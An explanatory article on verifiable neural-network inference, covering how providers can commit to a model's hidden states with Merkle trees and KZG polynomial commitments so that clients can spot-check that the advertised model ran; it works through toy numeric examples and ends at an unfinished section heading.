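# Checking a neural network's hidden states with cryptographic commitments and constant-size proofs

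## Hidden states, remote inference and the idea of committing first

Verifiable inference is the problem of checking that a remote computer ran a particular neural network correctly, without running the whole network again. Inference means using a trained model to produce an answer. The problem arises because most people use large language models by paying a provider, sending a prompt to its servers and receiving text. In one family of solutions, the provider first publishes a short cryptographic commitment to the network's hidden states, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. The client then picks a few steps of the run, and the provider must reveal the numbers at those steps and show that they follow from the model.

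The commitment stops the provider from changing its record of the run, but only a check of the arithmetic can show that the record is correct.

### From prompt to answer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each token position as having one running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes updates from the stream and adds them back to it.

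A layer makes two such updates. Its attention block mixes in information from the current and earlier positions, so that the vector for a pronoun can pick up something from the noun it refers to. Its feed-forward block then works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line, where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$:

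$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The server draws the next token from them, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

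The matrices in all these steps hold the weights, billions of numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt. The hidden states change with every prompt, but they are determined by the weights and the input, apart from small rounding differences between machines. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that in the standard design, the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Spot checks depend on this, because it means that someone who has the vectors after layer 11, for all positions so far, and the weights of layer 12 can recompute the vectors after layer 12 without running any other layer.

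### Why the text does not identify the model

The client sees none of these numbers, and the provider can save money by changing how it answers requests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what could change behind an endpoint (the address to which a client sends its requests): a smaller model at busy times, weights stored with fewer bits (quantization), skipped layers, a shortened context, a cheaper hidden system prompt, or a cached answer to someone else's similar question.

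Part of the difficulty is that the server samples tokens at random. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any answer could have come from any model with the same vocabulary, unless the server discards unlikely tokens before sampling. An answer may be more likely under one model than another without ruling out either.

A substitute model is hard to detect from its text alone when it is closely related to the original. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their own quantized copies, using 10,000 training samples per version. Across 32 combinations of model, precision and classifier, accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Earlier work with the same classifier setup found less similar models easier to tell apart, with accuracy of about 98%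 for unrelated models and about 80% for larger and smaller models of one series.

Asking the model what it is helps even less. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their parameter count or quantization, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. Questions about identity also became a much less accurate test when they put the instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" before prompts to three other models. A provider can disguise a model this way because the client does not see the added instruction.

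Substitution seems to happen in practice, at least among resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found 17 of them used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed a check of the model's statistical fingerprint. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These test results cover three resellers, not the companies that develop the models. A fingerprint that matches another model is also only probabilistic evidence of which model ran.

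Auditors can learn more by sending many queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor requests random digits and short random strings from an endpoint, because each model is biased in its own way when generating them. The auditor then compares the output with samples from a trusted reference endpoint. For pairs of models with sufficiently different biases, the method had an average 85% probability of detecting a service that diverted 30% of its requests to a substitute. However, the evidence builds up over independent queries and hardly at all within one long response, so the result applies to the endpoint as a whole. A client learns very little from it about whether a particular medical summary came from the advertised model.

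Hidden states are better evidence because rounding a weight changes the numbers the network computes from it, even when the server draws the same word. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) builds on a related observation from research on comparing networks: if two models' outputs differ enough, their internal activations must also differ somewhere.

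### Commit, challenge, open

Cryptographers call the provider the prover, because it runs the model and must show that it did so correctly. The verifier checks this, usually with far less computing power. The trace is the full list of hidden states that the prover says one run produced.

The full trace is too large for the prover to send. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) puts the intermediate tensors of LLaMA2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, at 33.1 MiB per token, so a 500-token answer would come with about 16 GiB of numbers. Asking for a few of those numbers afterwards would help the verifier little, because the prover could make up values to suit the request. A commitment addresses both problems. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes it as locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint, after which the prover can no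 longer change the data but can still reveal chosen parts and prove that they match.

Baser and colleagues give the example of a hospital workstation that sends a clinical record to a medical model in someone else's cloud. The exchange then has three moves:

1. **Commit.** The cloud provider runs the model, keeps the trace, and returns the diagnosis report together with a commitment to the trace.
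2. **Challenge.** The workstation picks a few steps of the run, for instance two layers, and names them to the provider.
3. **Open.** The provider reveals the committed values at those steps, each with a proof that it is the value at that position in the trace.

The order is essential. A provider that knew the challenged layers beforehand could compute those layers properly and invent the rest.

### Hash functions and the hash tree

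The simplest commitments of this kind need only a hash function, a public procedure $H$ that turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output. A good hash function is also collision-resistant, which means that nobody can find two different inputs with the same output, although such pairs exist because there are more inputs than outputs. SHA-256, which has 256-bit (32-byte) outputs, is a common choice, and the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard for website certificates, recommends it.

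A single hash of the entire trace would fix its contents, but the verifier would then need the entire trace to check any part of it. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this by hashing the pieces separately and then combining the hashes in pairs. Suppose the trace has eight entries, $x_1$ to $x_8$. The sign ‖ means that one string directly follows the other.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Leaves | $L_1 = H(x_1)$, $L_2 = H(x_2)$, and so on to $L_8 = H(x_8)$ |
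| Pairs | $P_{12} = H(L_1 ‖ L_2)$, $P_{34} = H(L_3 ‖ L_4)$, $P_{56} = H(L_5 ‖ L_6)$, $P_{78} = H(L_7 ‖ L_8)$ |
| Halves | $Q_{14} = H(P_{12} ‖ P_{34})$, $Q_{58} = H(P_{56} ‖ P_{78})$ |
| Root | $R = H(Q_{14} ‖ Q_{58})$ |

The root $R$ is the commitment, and the prover sends only that. To open the third entry later, the prover reveals $x_3$ and three sibling hashes: $L_4$, $P_{12}$ and $Q_{58}$. The verifier works upwards from the revealed value:

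1. It computes $L_3 = H(x_3)$.
2. It joins this with the first sibling to get $P_{34} = H(L_3 ‖ L_4)$.
3. It joins that with the second to get $Q_{14} = H(P_{12} ‖ P_{34})$.
4. It computes $H(Q_{14} ‖ Q_{58})$ and compares the result with the root it received at the start.

Laurie and colleagues (2012), in *Certificate Transparency*, call such a list of siblings an audit path. It contains the additional nodes needed to recompute the root from one leaf. The leaf's position determines whether each sibling goes on the left or the right, so the proof shows both that the value is in the tree and where it is. With SHA-256, the three siblings take 96 bytes. Doubling the number of leaves adds one hash, so a tree with about a million leaves needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

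Suppose the prover now wants to open the third entry as a different value. That value must lead to the same root, so at some step on the way up, two different inputs to $H$ must give the same output. Nobody knows how to find such a collision. A formal version of this argument proves position binding.

### An unchanged record and a correct record

The tree lets a verifier check whether the record has changed since the prover fixed it, but not whether the record was right to begin with. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a protocol that cuts the run into pieces, most of them about half a layer long, and commits to ("seals") the states at the boundaries between them. The paper says, "Sealing is a commitment step, not a correctness proof." Likewise, in the threat model of Baser and colleagues, a cheating provider may run a cheaper model and "commit consistently to the incorrect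 transcript".

We can illustrate this with a toy model that has seven layers, handles one token, and has a residual stream one number wide. The input state $x_1$ and the states after each layer, $x_2$ to $x_8$, fill the eight leaves of the tree above. Each layer multiplies the current state by the layer's weight and adds the result to the stream. The second layer's weight is 0.4 in the advertised model, but to save memory, the provider runs a copy in which it is 0.5.

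Suppose the state before the second layer is $x_2 = 10$. The advertised model would give $x_3 = 10 + 0.4 \times 10 = 14$, but the provider's copy gives 15. The provider records 15, continues through the other five layers, builds the tree and publishes the root. All the values it has committed to accurately record what it ran.

The verifier challenges the second layer. The provider opens $x_2 = 10$ with the siblings $L_1$, $P_{34}$ and $Q_{58}$, and $x_3 = 15$ with $L_4$, $P_{12}$ and $Q_{58}$. Both paths lead to the published root, so the record is unchanged. The verifier then computes 14 using the advertised weight, but the record has 15, so it rejects the run.

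The rejection depends on the verifier getting the weight, 0.4, from a source other than the provider. If the provider had supplied the weight along with the opening, it could have supplied 0.5, and the arithmetic would have agreed. Lim and Yong warn that a commitment to a model "binds particular weights, not a marketing name", so someone other than the provider has to establish which weights belong to the advertised model.

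Detection also depends on which layer the verifier challenges. Suppose the fifth layer has the same weight in both copies. A challenge there passes even if the states before and after it are both wrong, because the second still follows correctly from the first. The verifier can find the error only by challenging a layer where a wrong weight was introduced. Quantizing a real model usually alters weights in most layers, so the verifier can detect the change at many of them, but if a provider tampers with a single layer, the verifier can detect it only there. In Lim and Yong's largest experiment, on a model with 70 billion weights, the prover committed to the boundaries of all 163 pieces of the computation and proved the arithmetic of five.

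An altered prompt needs a separate check, because a provider that adds an instruction may still compute every layer correctly with the right weights, but on the wrong input. Lim and Yong therefore always check the pieces of the trace that involve the input and the output, to confirm that they match the client's prompt and the answer the client received. Some providers have legitimate system prompts that they want to keep secret, and Song's design requires them to commit to those prompts in advance.

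Song's proof shows that the provider holds a trace that fits the committed model and the answer, within public error thresholds. Even if the trace is correct at every step, it does not prove when or on which machine the computation took place. Song argues that the proof still removes the incentive to cheat, because producing such a trace afterwards takes at least as much work as running the model honestly.

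### The alternatives

The most direct check is to rerun the model, but this requires the weights and the hardware to run them, and clients usually turn to a provider because they lack these. A full cryptographic proof of every operation removes that requirement but takes the provider much more computation. In the comparison by Baser and colleagues, zkLLM, a system that produces such proofs, needed 803 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model whose inference took about 10 seconds. Statistical fingerprints of the output require no cooperation from the provider, but they assess an endpoint over many queries. Committing to the hidden states and checking a sample of them gives the client evidence about one specific answer, and Baser and colleagues measured 98.6 milliseconds of extra work for the provider on the same 10-second run. However, a wrong step may escape notice if no challenge lands on it.

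## What the commitment scheme must guarantee

The hash tree is a vector commitment, which lets someone commit to an ordered list and later open single positions. *Vector Commitments and their Applications* (Catalano and Fiore, 2013) gave the definition that later work builds on. It compares a commitment to a sealed envelope, whose message the sender cannot change and nobody else can read until the sender opens it. A commitment to a trace must prevent changes, but secrecy is optional, and Catalano and Fiore leave it out of their own schemes.

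### The four algorithms

A vector commitment for a list of $n$ values, $x_1$ to $x_n$, needs four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Who runs it | Result | In a hash tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | A trusted party, once | Public parameters $pp$ | The choice of hash function |
| Commit | The prover | A commitment $C$ to the whole list | The root |
| Open | The prover | The value $y$ at position $i$, with a proof $\pi$ | The entry and its sibling hashes |
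| Verify | The verifier | Accept or reject, given $C$, $i$, $y$ and $\pi$ | Recomputing the root and comparing |

Catalano and Fiore also include two algorithms, one for replacing an entry and one for updating old openings. Checking a single run requires neither, because the provider commits to a trace that is already complete.

Setup is trivial for a hash tree, but other schemes need a reference string, a set of public parameters that someone computes once from secret numbers and publishes. That person must then destroy the secrets. Anyone who keeps them can open a position to any value, so the guarantees below all assume an honest setup. Lim and Yong generated the parameters for their experiments locally, which they consider adequate for measuring performance but not secure against whoever ran the setup.

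### Correctness and succinctness

Cryptographers usually state a security requirement as a game. An attacker receives the public parameters and tries to produce a forbidden output, and the scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter $\lambda$, which sets the size of the numbers in the scheme. An efficient attacker's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $\lambda$, and a negligible chance shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in $\lambda$. At the common setting of $\lambda = 128$, an attack should take about $2^{128}$ operations.

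Correctness means that if someone chooses any list and runs Setup, Commit and Open as prescribed, Verify accepts the result at every position. If Verify sometimes rejected, a client could not tell a dishonest provider from a faulty scheme, and a provider might lose its payment for a run it had done properly. Catalano and Fiore's definition allows a negligible chance of failure, but Baser and colleagues prove that their scheme always accepts honest openings.

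For succinctness, Catalano and Fiore require that neither the commitment nor an opening grows with the length of the list. Without this limit, the problem would be trivial, because the prover could commit to each entry separately and send all the commitments. If each commitment were a 32-byte hash, that message would be longer than the trace, whose numbers usually take two or four bytes each. A hash tree has a constant-size root, but its openings grow with the logarithm of the list's length. Catalano, Fiore and colleagues treat logarithmic growth as meeting a relaxed version of the original requirement.

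The size limit does not apply to the public parameters. In one of the two schemes Catalano and Fiore propose, the commitment and each opening are single values of fixed size, but the parameters include one such value for every pair of positions. A list of a million entries would need about 500 billion of these values.

### Position binding

In the position-binding game, the attacker outputs a commitment $C$, a position $i$, two values $y$ and $y'$, and a proof for each value. It wins if the values differ and the verifier accepts both:

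$$y \neq y', \qquad \text{Verify}(pp, C, i, y, \pi) = \text{Verify}(pp, C, i, y', \pi') = \text{accept}$$

The attacker may produce $C$ by any method, not only by running the Commit algorithm. This matters for inference because the client distrusts the party that makes the commitment.

In the toy model from the previous section, the provider recorded $x_3 = 15$ instead of 14 and computed $x_4$ correctly from it. To pass a challenge, the provider would have to open $x_3$ as 14 if the verifier picks the second layer and as 15 if the verifier picks the third. Without this guarantee, it could open the same entry either way and pass either challenge, although no single value of $x_3$ satisfies both layers.

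Two valid proofs for the same query break the commitment scheme only if they prove different values. In the scheme of Baser and colleagues, when the data has two or more dimensions, anyone can turn a valid proof into another valid proof of the same value. This is harmless because the verifier uses only the value.

### Binding at points that hold no data

Some schemes convert the list into a polynomial that equals the listed values at certain points, then commit to the polynomial. The prover can open such a commitment at any point, including points where there is no data. This lets a verifier check a whole block of values with one opening.

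Suppose a block holds two numbers, 10 at point 1 and 15 at point 2, and the provider commits to the line through them, $f(X) = 5 + 5X$. The provider then falsely tells the verifier that the numbers are 10 and 14, which lie on the line $6 + 4X$. The verifier picks a random point, say 7, and asks the provider to open the commitment there. The committed line gives 40 and the claimed line gives 34, so the verifier rejects the claim. The two lines meet only at $X = 1$, so a random point almost always exposes the difference.

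Baser and colleagues use this method when a verifier recomputes an entry of a hidden state. The entry may depend on thousands of inputs, and opening each one separately would be slow, so the provider sends the block of inputs as a polynomial. The verifier then tests that polynomial against the commitment at one random point. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, the chance that a false block passes is at most the degree of the polynomial divided by the number of available points. Their scheme has more than $2^{254}$ such points.

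The method needs a version of position binding in which the verifier draws the point after the attacker has fixed the commitment. Without it, the provider could send 10 and 14 and then open the commitment at point 7 as 34. Baser and colleagues also prove this version, with a slightly better bound than for ordinary positions, where the proof relies on guessing in advance which position the attacker will use. A hash tree has no points between its entries, so its verifier must open every input it needs.

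### Knowing the whole trace

The example assumes that the commitment contains a particular line, whose value at point 7 is 40. Position binding does not guarantee this, because it only prevents anyone from opening the same point to two different values. The prover still may not know a complete set of values behind the commitment.

With a hash tree, a provider can commit without knowing a value for every entry. It could compute the left half of the eight-entry tree properly, use 32 random bytes as $Q_{58}$, and hash the two halves into a root. It could then open $x_1$ to $x_4$ as usual, but there would be no known values for $x_5$ to $x_8$. This does not break position binding, because the provider cannot open any entry in two ways. A verifier that treats a missing opening as a failure would still reject the provider whenever a challenge landed in the right half.

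The gap matters more for security proofs. Baser and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that the verifier accepts an incorrect trace, assuming that the prover ran the prescribed Commit algorithm on tensors (arrays of numbers) that it knows. Suppose the verifier accepts an opening whose value differs from the one in the tensor. A prover that knows the tensor can also compute the honest opening, so it has two valid openings of one position, which contradicts position binding. If the prover built the commitment in some other way, there may be no honest opening to compare with, and the argument does not apply. The proof therefore does not cover this case, although this is not a demonstrated attack. The assumption is still awkward because the provider is otherwise free to cheat.

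A stronger property, extractability, ensures that the prover knew the data behind the commitment. It requires that for any prover that can produce valid openings, there is an algorithm, called an extractor, that can recover the data. The client never runs the extractor; it only has to exist. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) requires this property, under the name knowledge soundness, in addition to binding. Its extractor has full access to the prover's internal state and must recover the committed polynomial from any evaluation.

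Hash trees are extractable in the random oracle model. This model treats the hash function as a random function that everyone must query through a central service, so the extractor can read the list of queries. It finds the query that produced the root, reads the two child hashes from it, and repeats this for each child down to the leaves. If no query produced a hash, as with the random bytes above, the extractor leaves the part of the trace under that hash blank. The prover has only a negligible chance of opening anything there, so a security proof can count the blank entries as wrong.

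For polynomial commitments like the one Baser and colleagues use, extraction is usually proved in the algebraic group model. In this model, an attacker can make new values only by combining those in the reference string, and must state the combination. Its coefficients are the coefficients of the committed polynomial, so the extractor can read them off. Baser and colleagues arrange their commitments in a tree and assume that each one is hashed before it becomes an entry in the next level, so extracting a whole tree would require both this model and the one that treats the hash as a random function. Both results are proved only for idealised settings, because real hash functions are not random functions and real attackers do not have to explain how they obtained a value.

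In an interactive protocol, the extractor can instead restart the prover from just after it committed, give it a different challenge each time and collect the openings. Position binding ensures that repeated openings of an entry agree, so the collected values form a single trace. Entries that the prover almost never opens stay blank, but the prover also fails almost every challenge that needs them. Arguments of this kind go back to work by Joe Kilian in 1992, which Anchuri and colleagues cite for a general theorem. The theorem concerns an ideal protocol in which the verifier can look up any entry of a fixed trace, and it states that replacing this access with any vector commitment raises the chance of accepting a wrong result by only a negligible amount. Anchuri and colleagues sketch the proof and refer to the earlier work for the details.

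### Hiding

Hiding is defined by a separate game, in which the attacker chooses two lists, receives a commitment to one of them, and must tell which one it is. The attacker may also ask for openings at positions where the two lists agree. The commitment is hiding if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing.

A deterministic commitment always gives the same result for the same data, so it cannot pass this test. The attacker can commit to both lists itself and compare the results with the commitment it received. The plain hash tree is deterministic, and its openings can also reveal values that were not opened. When the provider opens $x_3$, it also reveals the sibling hash $L_4 = H(x_4)$. If each leaf holds a single two-byte number, $x_4$ has only 65,536 possible values, and the verifier can hash all of them to find the one that matches.

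Catalano and Fiore describe a general way to keep unopened entries hidden, which is to commit to each entry with an ordinary hiding commitment and then build the vector commitment over those commitments. In a hash tree, the prover can hash each entry together with a fresh random string and reveal that string only when opening the entry.

The scheme of Baser and colleagues is also deterministic, which they use to locate errors when several providers each run some of a model's layers. The provider that hands over a hidden state and the one that receives it can both commit to it. Honest providers get identical commitments, so a mismatch shows which handover went wrong. However, an outsider can make the same comparison. In the hospital example, someone who sees the commitment and the diagnosis report and suspects that the record is one of a thousand could run the model on each candidate, commit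 to the hidden state, and check for a match. Rounding differences between machines would make this unreliable for deep layers, but the first state is easy to reproduce exactly because it is only a table lookup of the prompt's tokens.

Even a hiding commitment does not protect the values that the provider opens. A zero-knowledge check, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, requires more than a hiding commitment. In a comparison table, Baser and colleagues mark their system as preserving the privacy of the inference. However, their security proof for the commitment covers correctness and position binding but not hiding, and their audit gives the verifier the input values of every entry it recomputes. The privacy claim makes sense in comparison with TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprinting method whose verifier has to rerun the model and sees the activations, but the verifier still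 learns some values. Baser and colleagues leave "fully confidential settings" to future work that would add encryption.

Lim and Yong's system does not mask the values in its proofs, and they write that the proofs may reveal information about the weights and the internal values of the computation. Anchuri and colleagues also state that their protocol is not zero-knowledge. In their protocol, the provider opens both weights and activations, so a client who requests many audits can gradually collect parts of the model.

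### Tying the commitment to a model and a request

A vector commitment fixes a list of numbers, but the verifier also needs to know what the numbers mean, which the surrounding protocol must specify.

The verifier needs a fixed reference for the model. Anchuri and colleagues use a separate commitment to the weights, published in a public repository at the end of training, and the provider opens weights from it during the check. This commitment must also be binding, so that an attacker cannot feasibly find two different models with the same commitment. Lycklama and colleagues explain that a zero-knowledge proof of an inference shows only that some model ran correctly unless the proof is linked to a commitment like this one. When the weights must stay secret, proving that link can take a lot of computation. In earlier systems, it took more than 90% of the prover's time for some models. For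 VGG, an image-recognition network, the methods in *Artemis* reduced the overhead of these checks from a factor of 11.5 to 1.2.

The same weights can give different answers with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or a different rule for choosing the next token. Lim and Yong therefore want a public registry to fix both, along with the normalization parameters, the structure of the network and the version of the proving software. Their prototype produces hashes of the main weights and the scaling data, and they call these hashes necessary but not sufficient.

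The commitment scheme must tie the prompt to the start of the trace and the answer to its end. In the toy model, if every state from $x_2$ to $x_8$ is zero, layers two to seven all pass, because zero plus any multiple of zero is zero. Only a check that starts from the client's actual input reveals the problem. Lim and Yong tested the other end by changing one token of GPT-2's answer after the proof was complete, and the verifier rejected it. The answer check doesn't catch a provider that invents a state near the end of the network and computes the final step correctly from it, because the answer then does follow from the committed record.

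When one trace covers several requests, the verifier must also establish which text belongs to which client. Lim and Yong combine up to twelve requests in one computation and give each a fixed range of token positions. The verifier checks that each client's prompt appears at the start of its range and is followed by the answer that client received. Without this check, clients could receive each other's answers along with a valid proof for the group.

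The commitment must fix the shape of the data because a list of six numbers could describe two tokens with three numbers each or three tokens with two. It must also tie each entry to a definite place in the network. If the provider could commit separately to the output of the second layer and the input of the third, it could record 14 in one and 15 in the other, and both layers would pass. Position binding would not prevent this because the two values are in different positions. Lim and Yong prevent it with a complete list of the boundaries between pieces of the computation, giving the commitment, shape and location of each. Neighbouring pieces share a single committed value. The verifier works out the expected layout from its own copy of the model's description and compares the provider's list with it. In tests with synthetic models, the verifier rejected an altered list, an altered boundary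 commitment, a missing proof and a proof checked against a different model.

### Adding commitments together

Some commitments have a further property, additive homomorphism, which lets a verifier check sums without opening anything. It comes from placing the data in an exponent. Since $2^3 \times 2^4 = 2^7$, multiplying two powers adds their exponents, and multiplying two such commitments gives the commitment to the sum of their contents. For tensors $T_1$ and $T_2$ of the same shape, committed with the same parameters:

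$$C_{T_1 + T_2} = C_{T_1} \cdot C_{T_2}$$

Raising a commitment to the power $a$ multiplies every committed value by $a$. A hash tree lacks this property because the hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of its terms.

Baser and colleagues give an example from federated learning, in which many participants train a model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. Each participant commits to its update, and the server publishes a commitment to the total. Anyone can multiply the participants' commitments and compare the product with the server's value, so a server that drops an update is almost certain to be caught. With $n$ participants, the check takes $n-1$ multiplications, however large the updates are, and nobody has to see the updates to perform it. The check does not show that any participant computed its update honestly.

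The residual stream also consists of sums, since each layer adds its attention and feed-forward updates to the previous state. If a provider committed to the updates as well as the states, the verifier could check each of these additions in this way, but Baser and colleagues commit only to the states. The check also requires exact equality, and computers round the result when they add floating-point numbers, so an honest run might fail unless the numbers were encoded to avoid this. Most of a layer's computation does not consist of adding whole tensors. Matrix multiplication mixes entries within a tensor, and softmax is not linear, so the verifier has to check these steps by other means.

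### What a commitment cannot show

Even with all these guarantees, an unchanged record can still be wrong, because the security games don't check the model's computation. An attacker wins only if it can open one position to two different values, open a commitment without knowing the data in it, or learn what a commitment contains. A provider could therefore commit to a trace of random values and open every entry on request, and an extractor would recover the same random values.

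## How a constant-size opening works

An opening in a hash tree grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg (2010), in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*, described an alternative, now called KZG after their initials. Its commitment is a single value of fixed size, and so is the proof for any position, however long the list is.

### From a list to a polynomial

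KZG works in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$. Addition and multiplication keep only the remainder after dividing by $p$. With $p = 101$, $14 \times 8 = 112$ becomes 11. Division also works, because every number except zero has an inverse. For example, $8 \times 38 = 304 = 3 \times 101 + 1$, so $1/8 = 38$. Nothing in a finite field needs rounding, so the prover and the verifier get exactly the same result. Hidden states are usually floating-point numbers, so the provider has to convert them to field elements before it commits.

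Suppose a list has the values 5, 8 and 13 at positions 0, 1 and 2. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 takes these values at these points:

$$f(X) = X^2 + 2X + 5$$

In the same way, any $n$ values determine one polynomial of degree at most $n-1$. Finding it is called interpolation.

To prove that position 2 holds 13, the prover subtracts 13 from $f$. The result, $X^2 + 2X - 8$, is zero at $X = 2$, and a polynomial that is zero at a point $\omega$ is always divisible by $X - \omega$:

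$$f(X) - 13 = (X + 4)(X - 2)$$

If the claimed value is false, the division leaves a remainder. With 12 instead of 13, the right-hand side becomes $(X+4)(X-2) + 1$, so no polynomial can serve as the quotient. A correct quotient therefore proves the value. However, the quotient for a list of a million entries has almost a million coefficients, and the verifier would also need $f$ to check it. KZG replaces both polynomials with their values at one secret point.

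### Computing at a secret point

Call the secret point $\tau$. An equation between polynomials holds at every point, so it holds at $\tau$. If $\tau = 10$, then $f(10) = 125$, which is 24 modulo 101. The quotient is $10 + 4 = 14$, and $X - 2$ is 8. The check is

$$24 - 13 = 11 = 14 \times 8$$

where the last step again uses $112 = 11$ modulo 101.

One secret point is enough because different polynomials agree at only a few points, and the prover can't choose polynomials to agree at a point it doesn't know. One random point exposed a false block of values in the previous section for the same reason. If the prover falsely claims 12, the claim passes for at most two of the 101 possible secrets, whatever quotient of degree at most 1 it offers. For a list of a million entries in a field with more than $2^{254}$ elements, the chance that a false claim passes is below one in $2^{230}$.

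The prover must now compute $f(\tau)$ without knowing $\tau$. It can do this in a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied together. In the groups that KZG uses, every element is a power of one element $g$, the generator. The powers repeat after $p$ steps, so exponents follow the arithmetic of the field. Computing $g^a$ from $a$ is fast, but recovering $a$ from $g^a$, called finding a discrete logarithm, is infeasible for ordinary computers in a large, well-chosen group.

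The reference string consists of powers of $\tau$ in this form: $g, g^{\tau}, g^{\tau^2}$ and so on up to the highest degree anyone will need. The prover combines them using the coefficients of $f$:

$$C = g^{\tau^2} \cdot (g^{\tau})^2 \cdot g^5 = g^{\tau^2 + 2\tau + 5} = g^{f(\tau)}$$

This is the commitment. The proof is $\pi = g^{\tau} \cdot g^4 = g^{\tau + 4}$, the quotient in the same form.

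The powers of 64 modulo 607 form a group of 101 elements, which is small enough to write out. The prover and the verifier work only with the numbers in the last column.

| Quantity | Exponent (secret) | Group element (public) |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 1 | 64 |
| $g^{\tau}$ | 10 | 288 |
| $g^{\tau^2}$ | 100 | 313 |
| Commitment $C$ | 24 | 309 |
| Proof $\pi$ | 14 | 450 |

In this example, anyone could find $\tau$ by listing powers of 64 until they reached 288. Real systems use far larger groups made of points on an elliptic curve, which has the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$ with coordinates in a finite field. To combine two points, one draws the line through them, finds the third point where it meets the curve, and reflects that point across the horizontal axis.

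Baser and colleagues use the BLS12-381 curve. Its group has between $2^{254}$ and $2^{255}$ elements, and they estimate that finding a discrete logarithm in it with Pollard's rho, the standard general method, takes about $2^{127.4}$ group operations. Each coordinate of a point has 381 bits. The first coordinate determines the second up to its sign, so a point fits into 48 bytes. A KZG commitment and a proof on this curve therefore take 48 bytes each.

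### The pairing check

The verifier receives the value 13 and the proof 450. It divides the commitment by $g^{13}$ to get $g^{11}$, which is 222 in the small group, and divides $g^{\tau}$ by $g^2$ to get $g^8$, which is 498. It now has to check that the exponents satisfy $14 \times 8 = 11$, but it sees only 450, 498 and 222. Multiplying 450 by 498 doesn't help, because it adds the exponents and gives $g^{22}$.

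A pairing solves this problem. It is a function $e$ that takes two group elements and returns an element of another group, the target group, such that

$$e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^{ab}$$

The verifier accepts the value $y$ at position $\omega$ if

$$e(C \cdot g^{-y},\, g) = e(\pi,\, g^{\tau - \omega})$$

The exponent on the left is $f(\tau) - y$, and the one on the right is the quotient at $\tau$ multiplied by $\tau - \omega$. In the example both are 11. KZG needs only one such multiplication, which is all a pairing allows, because the result lies in the target group and cannot be paired again. Most groups have no known efficient pairing, so KZG requires special curves. BLS12-381 pairs elements from two different groups, whereas Kate and colleagues use a single group to keep the presentation simple and note that the scheme adapts easily to two.

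The verifier's work doesn't depend on the length of the list, but the prover's work grows with it. For each opening, the prover has to divide a polynomial with as many coefficients as the list has entries and combine a similar number of group elements.

The commitment described so far is deterministic, so it is not hiding. Kate and colleagues give a second version that adds a random polynomial $\hat f$ and a second generator $h$, making the commitment $g^{f(\tau)} h^{\hat f(\tau)}$. An opening then reveals $\hat f(\omega)$ along with $f(\omega)$. If the prover opens no more positions than the degree of $\hat f$, the other values stay hidden even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. This version needs a reference string twice as long.

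### Forging an opening with the secret

Someone who knows that $\tau = 10$ doesn't need a quotient polynomial. To "prove" that position 2 holds 12, this person looks for a number that gives $24 - 12 = 12$ when multiplied by 8. The answer is $12 \times 38 = 456$, which is 52 modulo 101. The false proof is $g^{52}$, and the check passes:

$$24 - 12 = 12 = 52 \times 8$$

The verifier receives 512 instead of the honest proof, 450, and cannot tell that anything is wrong, so whoever creates $\tau$ must destroy it.

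The false exponent is the honest one plus 38, and 38 is $1/8$, or $1/(\tau - \omega)$. An attacker without the secret would therefore need $g^{1/(\tau-\omega)}$. Kate and colleagues assume that an efficient attacker who is given $g, g^{\tau}, \ldots, g^{\tau^t}$ has only a negligible probability of finding any number $c$ together with $g^{1/(\tau + c)}$. This is the $t$-strong Diffie–Hellman assumption ($t$-SDH).

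Position binding holds if the $t$-SDH problem is hard, because an attacker who could prove two different values at the same position could also solve that problem. If an attacker produces accepted proofs for both 13 and 12 at position 2, dividing one proof by the other gives $g^{52-14} = g^{38} = g^{1/(\tau - 2)}$, which solves the $t$-SDH problem with $c = -2$. If the values differ by more than 1, one more exponentiation removes the extra factor from the exponent. The commitment $C$ cancels out in the division, so the argument holds however the attacker made it.

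In *Polynomial Commitment Schemes*, Rothmann (2026) checked this argument by computer, along with proofs of KZG's other security properties. The check removes doubt about the reasoning from $t$-SDH to binding, but $t$-SDH is still an assumption.

### Set-up ceremonies

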